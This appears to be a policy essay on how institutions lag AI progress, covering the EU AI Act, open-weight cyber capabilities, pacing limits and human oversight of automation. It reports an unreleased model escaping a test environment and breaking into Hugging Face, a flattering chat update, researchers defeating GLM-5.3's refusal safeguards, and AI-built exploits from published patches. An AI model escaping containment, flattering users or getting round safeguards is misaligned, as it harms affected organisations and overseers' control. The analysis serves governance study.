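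Students may not be adapting well. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 graduates in 2030 and has to guess what employers will want by then. After the dot-com crash, the number of computing degrees awarded in the United States fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009, then rose far above its old peak. If firms in 2030 need people who can supervise programming agents, some students who avoided computing in 2026 will have guessed wrong.

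Universities and schools change what they teach more slowly. Two professional bodies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, publish model curricula for computing degrees, and recent full revisions have each taken about ten years. The latest, CS2023, predates today's programming agents. Individual lecturers can change their courses in a term, but a whole degree improves only when many lecturers change theirs together.

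In England's last major reform of school computing, writing the new curriculum took less time than preparing teachers to teach it. In January 2012 the government announced that it would scrap the old curriculum, which critics said taught little more than office software. Schools began teaching the new one, which included programming from the age of five, in September 2014, 32 months later. Many teachers had never programmed, but the government did not open a national centre to train them until November 2018, 82 months after the announcement. The EU similarly wrote its rules for high-risk AI before the standards were ready.

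Teacher training in AI has begun sooner. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the share of school districts that had trained teachers in AI rose from 23 per cent in autumn 2023 to 48 per cent a year later. That is fast for schools, but about half of districts still had no such training two years after ChatGPT appeared. Teachers are also unlikely to learn in a single session how to redesign homework that a chatbot can do.

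Governments have found it hard to require training in workplaces, too. Since February 2025 the AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, but it prescribes no course or certificate. Nine months later the European Commission proposed dropping this general duty. The Commission and national governments would encourage AI literacy instead, and training duties would remain for those who use high-risk systems. The building firm's clerk would then depend largely on her employer's goodwill for training.

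### Learning by releasing early

OpenAI responds to Collingridge's dilemma with iterative deployment, which puts its case for a gradual transition to AGI into practice. It releases increasingly capable systems one after another so that the company and society can learn from each system while that system is still fairly easy to control.

Good evidence supports the part about developers. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests did not stop it from releasing an update that made its chat model flatter users, but users noticed the problem and the company began withdrawing the update within days. All five steps went quickly because OpenAI controlled the product and could restore the previous version.

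The evidence about society is more mixed. ChatGPT's release probably helped to get general-purpose models into the AI Act, and STOC could write sensible rules about AI because its members had used it in their own research. If companies had kept these systems private, lawmakers and researchers would have had to prepare using only descriptions of them. But nobody can observe how society would have adapted if OpenAI had released its systems more slowly. OpenAI also earns money from early release, so even if the doctrine is right, it needs better evidence than the company's own account.

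Iterative deployment works best when society can respond to one system before a much better one arrives. A rough measure of how far behind a rule falls is

n = C / r,

where C is the time an institution takes to respond, r is the time between major releases, and n is the number of releases that arrive during the response. Suppose a significantly better model comes out every six months. A conference that revises its rules once a year is two releases behind. England's new curriculum would have been about five behind when teaching began, and the AI Act more than ten when enforcement began. Slower releases would reduce n, but so would faster institutions.

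Falling ten releases behind matters less if a rule does not depend on the technology's details. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster uses a pen or an AI model. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said the EU's AI Act needed no update for AI agents because it was technology-neutral (Axios, *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI*, 2026).

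### When the agent escapes before release

The Act's definition of an AI system covers agents, since it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission has also said that developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must consider how those models behave as agents, though it called its thinking about agents preliminary.

Within weeks, a case arose that the drafters had not planned for. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations during its own tests. The EU had no way to detect these incidents itself. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that lawmakers had learned of the OpenAI escape "from a corporate blog", The Next Web reported.

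A dispute followed over whether the law applied at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report serious incidents covers only models already on the market, so OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting this one to the AI Office.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published in October, gives two opposing views on whether the AI Act covers agents that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats the main quotations. The lawyer Barry Scannell said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would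 not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good reason for somebody to be responsible, but it does not show that the Act makes the AI Office responsible. On an ordinary reading, a company places a product on the market by choosing to supply it. OpenAI did not choose to supply anything to Hugging Face, so the official's position holds only if an escape counts as a kind of release.

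Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), published before the incidents, suggests another route. Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act applies as soon as a company starts using a system internally, unless the system's only purpose is scientific research. If OpenAI's staff were already using the escaped model for ordinary work, the research exemption might not apply. Apollo concedes that the question is open, and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

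The exemption may also be too narrow for some researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code and models alongside their papers could become liable under the Act, because publishing may count as placing them on the market. Because the drafters treated release as the moment when risk begins, a university group that shares a small model could face duties that a company avoids while testing a far more dangerous one in private.

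That was a reasonable lesson to draw from tools, because an unreleased program for reading invoices cannot hurt anyone when nobody outside the company sees its output. But an agent with internet access can do harm before it has any customers. Iterative deployment has the same weakness, since the public cannot learn from an unreleased system unless its developer chooses to describe what happened.

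Other lessons carry over better. In October the AI Office used the Commission's general power to demand information, after judging the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Its questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). STOC's video rule should also carry over to agents, because it tests whether a person understands the paper and so works equally well if an agent did all the research. Rules that make a named person answerable, or that apply wherever harm occurs, depend less on how the technology reaches the public.

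Aviation offers a model for closing the gap in the Act. Küsters notes that independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, presumably because prototypes can also harm people on the ground. The Commission could ask for similar reports on AI tests through guidance or its code of practice, which would be quicker than amending the Act. But guidance cannot override an exemption in the Act, and a company facing a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales would have good reason to challenge the guidance in court.

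*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. That would be five or six months after the first disclosure, and the legal question would still be unsettled. If the Commission instead proposed an amendment in January 2027, and lawmakers moved as fast as they did on the postponement, it would take effect around September. Developers will run many more tests with more capable agents in those months.

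## How much time delayed release and slower development can buy

Even a fast amendment to the AI Act would take most of a year, so it matters whether anyone can delay the technology in the meantime. Companies and governments can delay the release of a finished model, which keeps a dangerous ability away from criminals for a while. They can also slow development so that the ability appears later.

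### The adaptation buffer

When a frontier model becomes able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, some time passes before models that can do the same become widely available. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She thinks society should use it to build defences, because by then people know what criminals will soon be able to do.

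The buffer always runs out because matching a fixed level of performance keeps getting cheaper, even as building the best model of the day gets more expensive. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

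For this reason she rejects a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, secure model weights and build safeguards into the models. She is open to all three measures, but expects them to become more invasive and less effective over time.

A buffer can be longer if dangerous models spread later or if people see the danger earlier. As an example of early warning, Toner cites OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She thinks this warning was clear enough to start work on defences, even though the models had not yet reached that point.

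### Three months or six and a half

Estimates of the buffer's current length differ by a factor of two. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, it finds the date when the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but criminals can download either model.

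Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. In October, the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The main reason for the difference is probably that open-weight developers catch up faster in some skills than in others. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was only 95 days behind in general ability at its release. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found it far behind at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The Decoder suggests that this may be due to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model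 is closed and refuses to write exploits, its answers provide little training material for that skill.

The gap varies even within cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on 70 short tasks, each of which tested a specific skill. It was nearly seven months behind on simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested fewer networks than tasks.

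The two headline figures also come from different dates and different lists of models. The gap grows by one day each day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, after Epoch AI had made its estimate. Raschka also leaves out closed models that the public cannot use, so a company with early access to one has longer to prepare than his figure implies.

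For a hospital worried about hacking, six and a half months is the better estimate of the gap, but the gap may shrink. AISI measured a cybersecurity gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), concludes that the gap has broadly held since then. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

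A buffer can also end without a new model. Toner warns that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders no warning.

### The part that defenders can use

Defenders cannot use the whole gap, because they need time to notice the danger and respond. A simple estimate of what they have left is

U = G − (R + F + I),

where U is the usable buffer, G is the gap, R is the time to recognise the danger, F is the time to develop a fix and I is the time to install it.

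Suppose, with invented figures apart from the gap, that a frontier model learns to break into a common type of hospital record system. The software's maker needs a month to realise this and two months to write a fix. Hospitals then need five months to test and install it, because they cannot risk losing patients' records. With a gap of 6.5 months,

6.5 − 1 − 2 − 5 = −1.5,

so for a month and a half, criminals can break into hospitals that are still waiting for the fix. If the gap were only three months, they would have five months to do so.

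The hospitals could close the shortfall by installing the fix in three months instead of five, which would leave half a month to spare. Better forecasting could also close it. If the software's maker had learned of the threat from tests on earlier models two months before the dangerous model appeared, R would be −2 instead of 1, and the usable buffer would be a month and a half. Delaying the open-weight model's release by three more months would have the same effect, but the hospitals don't control that.

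The estimate is rough, since some of the steps can overlap and attackers also need time to plan. It also describes a typical hospital. Attackers tend to look for the slowest hospitals, and one that takes a year to install the fix is exposed for months after the others are safe.

### Cybersecurity in 2026

In 2026 the software industry went through all these steps with a real model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar.

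Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code were faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model that was already on general sale.

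In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost none of the ten thousand flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Some of the secrecy was reasonable, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and the industry usually allows 90 days for repairs. But outsiders could not check how many of the flaws were dangerous.

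Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding it gained less time than Anthropic thinks, because attackers could already use the others. AISI's tests suggest that Mythos Preview is better at least at carrying out attacks, since it was the first model to complete both simulated attacks AISI had set up at the time.

The head start lasted about five months. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's open-weight model could also build complete attacks by itself. Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons. In August, ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no other Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as the reason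 for such a delay.

Z.ai also added several layers of protection to the model. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI says open-weight models generally have the same weakness, because people who run a model themselves can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are public, nobody can lengthen the buffer.

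The five months helped some organisations more than others. The first 50 partners needed almost no time to recognise the danger, because Anthropic told them about it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations were invited in June. They had roughly three months left. Most schools and small hospitals had to wait for other people's patches and then install them.

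Installation now matters even more than the simple estimate suggests, because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. Firefox's developers publish some repairs before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Jaeho Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 studied such repairs and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Publishing a fix for a flaw that nobody else has found can therefore put users at risk until they receive the update.

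Installing updates in a hurry has its own risks. In November a string of outages hit large American organisations. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the director of national intelligence attributed one of them, at the National Security Agency, to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. There was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. A hospital that cuts its testing from five months to one reduces the risk of a break-in but increases the risk that the update will take its records offline.

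Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has tried to judge how much the delay helped. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been mostly fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October" followed, and the security teams who respond to cyberattacks were reportedly under strain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

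Defenders had been patching for five months when GLM-5.3 came out, so the quiet September that Lambert cites could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked. His point that a flaw is only one part of an attack is stronger. The Firefox exploit, for example, is useless to an attacker who cannot get anyone to visit the malicious page.

### Restricting access or building resilience

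The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about misuse. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it can gain dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. In his view, this justifies extraordinary government action, including restrictions on what companies can release.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has been shown, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They do not rule out such interventions, but the more of these features one has, the stronger the justification they want for it. They would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

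Their best evidence is the history of cybersecurity. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download these programs, but defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. After the early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching it. Governments did not restrict access to computers.

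Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions are brittle, because one discovery that cuts the cost of training could make them ineffective overnight, whereas better defences protect a bank wherever an attack comes from. Keeping the gap open for years, rather than delaying a few releases, would require governments to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and perhaps control the movement of researchers. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

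The main argument for restriction is that open release is permanent. A company can still release a harmless model after a three-month delay, but it cannot take back a dangerous one it has already published. A short delay can also help defenders a lot if they are nearly ready. In the hospital example, two more months would remove the shortfall. Fuzzers are also an imperfect comparison because they find flaws that a skilled person usually has to turn into attacks, while Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can do both steps.

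Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard to put into practice, because it requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to change what they do. They think the American government is bad at organising this, and say this is one reason it is tempted by restrictions, which the executive can impose alone. A government that chose resilience over restrictions and then failed to fund it would end up without either.

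The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that defenders could use the time. Thompson does not say exactly which restrictions he wants. They disagree mainly over measures to extend the gap beyond a few months, and the events of 2026 support Kapoor and Narayanan on this point. GLM-5.3 arrived after five months even though the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. But the unpatched open-source flaws show that a five-month delay is not enough by itself to produce resilience.

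Biological threats are a harder case because people can't be patched like software. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many viruses, some of which would take years. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders now, before anyone knows which model is dangerous. Screening makes the length of the buffer less important, though it wouldn't stop an attacker who already has the materials.

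### If only the leaders slow down

Delaying a release does little to reduce the risk that AI systems escape human control, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released. Toner says her argument does not cover this risk. Slowing development could reduce it and would also lengthen lead time in ordinary work, but only if enough developers take part.

Suppose a leading company would develop a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight developer would match it in July. If only the leader slows down and gets there in April, criminals still have the ability in July, so the leader's partners have three months to prepare instead of six. The result is better if the open-weight developer relies on copying the leader, because it is then delayed too. If both are delayed by three months, the partners still have six months to prepare, and everyone has three more months before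 the ability first appears.

### American review before release

The United States government has gone further than most in delaying releases. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) cites one analysis that treats this as a licensing system in practice.

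A planned release triggers the review, so the framework adds at most a month unless the government objects. That month is mainly useful for recognising a danger earlier. In the hospital example, it would cut the shortfall from 1.5 months to half a month, but only if the government warned the software's maker straight away.

Foreign developers can avoid the framework, and so can any company that uses a model only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July had not been released. The framework has also hurt customers, who lost access to two of Anthropic's models for 19 days, and weakened public accountability. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

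Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their reply when the order was still a rumour. They placed voluntary tests before release fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and warned that licensing would come next. The forced withdrawal has all three features they attribute to such measures: it restricted a toolmaker, it did so in anticipation of harm, and it used a power over exports that Congress had not designed for this purpose. It also suggests that a government can act within days, faster than any legislature can.

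### A legal speed limit

Members of Congress have proposed putting such powers into law, but none of the three major proposals has become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

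The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, goes furthest in slowing development. It would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for similar measures. His five principles for legislation include embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

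A decision by the regulator would trigger the limit, and the time it added would depend on when the limit started. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a firm waiting for the 99-fold growth that separates 50 per cent reliability from 99 per cent would wait about 24 months. A law that doubled the doubling time from the first day would extend the wait to 48 months. If the same law took effect after 18 months, five of the necessary 6.6 doublings would already have happened. The rest would take about 12 months instead of 6, so the law would add six months to the wait instead of two years.

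Developers outside the United States could ignore the limit, and American companies might move some of their work abroad. People would also wait longer for useful products and medical research. Evaluators inside the companies would make cheating harder, but they would need a measure of capability that everyone accepts. AI companies have only begun to look for one.

### A ceiling on training

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing limits on how well models predict text. Developers would agree on common limits and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's equivalent data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

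The measure comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its perplexity is

P = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of pieces in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of the same number, and it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become too easy.

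Perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o, which scored 127 on a capability index, and o3, which scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would push companies to do more of this training, which has its own safety problems.

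Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the company's algorithms and training data.

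The limit might also let progress build up, because researchers would keep finding better training methods while it was in force, and a company that later crossed it could use them all at once. Institutions would then face a year or two of change in a few months. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the extra time is worth having unless the later rush does more harm than the delay did good. They would prefer to also restrict research into better training methods, though that would be much harder to enforce.

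A simple version of the slowdown would last at least a few months. Pachocki's could last much longer, because it would continue until researchers reach a milestone in monitoring, and nobody knows when that will be. Its advantage over a fixed delay is that it would end only once monitoring had improved. A company that refused to sign the agreement could carry on as before, while those that signed would give up some of their lead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide up their computing power. These figures would help outsiders see whether a slowdown was real, if independent evaluators could check them.

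### Stopping at tools

Anthony Aguirre argues for stopping short of building AI systems that can replace people altogether. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks a system can safely have one of these, or two with great care, but that governments should prevent anyone from building a system with all three until people know how to control it.

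He relies mainly on controlling computing power. Governments would require companies to report how much they use, and would cap the amount used for both training and running AI. Because only a few companies make the specialised chips, he thinks officials could enforce the caps partly through security features in the hardware. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, while developers of safer designs would be exempt from strict liability.

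This could add far more time than the other proposals, perhaps decades, but it needs the widest agreement. A government that thought its rival was secretly building AGI would have a strong reason to do the same. The caps would also have to keep falling as training methods improved, which is the same trend that leads Toner to expect dangerous abilities to end up on laptops. A cap loose enough to spare harmless uses might soon restrict very little.

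Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* acknowledges that cures for diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback. Aguirre argues that human scientists with AI tools could still deliver most of the benefits, and that people can still build AGI after waiting but can't undo it after rushing. This argument is strong for people who will outlive the wait, but less attractive to someone with a disease that AGI might have cured in time. How much that person would lose depends on how much more AGI could do than good tools.

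Aguirre's plan would let some AI systems work without human review. He counts a narrow autonomous system as a tool if its developers can guarantee limits on what it does. Software that pays a building firm's invoices without a clerk is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent, so he would allow it. The firm's lead time could therefore end as early as it would without his caps, and its auditor, bank and insurer would still have to be ready by then.

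## Keeping people competent when they work with AI

Extra time helps only if people use it to get better at supervising AI, but everyday use of AI can make them worse at it. For example, a building firm could formally keep its clerk in charge of payments for years, even as she comes to approve almost everything and forgets how to reconcile an account herself.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

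Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Operators tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average just when they are out of practice. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an emergency leaves no time for this.

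The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 fits her description. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little experience flying by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died.

Watching the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong, so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

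She also worried about the next generation, because the people who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. AI now raises the same concern. A clerk who matched invoices by hand for ten years knows what a suspicious one looks like, but the clerk who replaces her in 2030 may never have processed one without software. Tests of today's reviewers may therefore overestimate how well future reviewers will do.

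Even a well-trained person may defer to a machine too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that was usually right. Those with the computer missed events that it did not report. They also followed its advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be completely reliable.

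### When review lowers accuracy

A reviewer can also do harm by trusting the machine too little. Suppose an AI system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The reviewer corrects 40 of its 100 errors but overturns 60 of its right answers. The final number of right answers is

900 + 40 − 60 = 880,

so accuracy falls from 90 to 88 per cent. The reviewer may still feel useful, because she remembers the 40 errors she caught and may never learn about the 60 she introduced.

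In general, review changes accuracy by

e × f − (1 − e) × b,

where e is the AI's error rate, f is the share of its errors that the reviewer fixes, and b is the share of its right answers that she breaks. In the example, e is 10 per cent, f is 40 per cent and b is about 6.7 per cent.

The result would reverse if the reviewer overturned only 20 right answers, which would raise accuracy to 92 per cent. It would also reverse with a weaker system, because her corrections outnumber her mistakes whenever the AI is right less than about 86 per cent of the time. If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, her review would raise accuracy to about 83 per cent.

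Another option is to show her fewer cases. Suppose the system can identify the 200 cases where its answers are least certain, and these contain 70 of its 100 errors. If she corrects errors and spoils right answers at the same rates as before, she will correct 28 and spoil about 9. That brings accuracy to about 92 per cent while she reviews only a fifth as many cases.

One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. If missing a tumour is far more harmful than ordering an unnecessary scan, a hospital may sensibly accept 60 unnecessary scans to find 40 tumours, and accuracy would be the wrong measure. For the reviewer in the example to be worth having, an error she fixes must be at least one and a half times as harmful as one she introduces, before counting her wages.

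### What experiments on teams have found

A person and an AI system work well together if the pair does better than either would alone, which researchers call synergy. Many studies use the easier standard of augmentation, which requires only that the pair does better than the person alone. In the invoice or hospital examples, augmentation is not a reason to keep the person, because the AI might do better without her.

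Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. They measured each result in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than people working alone but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone, so using only the better one would have given better results.

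The average combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the pair beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One of the pooled studies tested both cases with the same design and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, so they correct many errors and change few right answers.

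Most of these experiments predate ChatGPT-style systems or used simpler ones. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's October 2026 update on generative AI, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown. The shortfall estimate also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself.

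The update covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so it probably includes few on the newest models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot from November, provides some evidence on these. It randomly assigned people to work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

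That is a large gain from changing the model on the same task, though a pilot with one task is weak evidence about research in general. The figure also compares people working with different models, so it measures how much a better model adds to a person's work, not how much the person adds to the model's.

### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, when working without the software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software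 to 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, because doctors who find fewer adenomas leave more cancers to develop. But the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal, and none of the changes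 was statistically significant. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. After its removal their rate was 36.3 per cent, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

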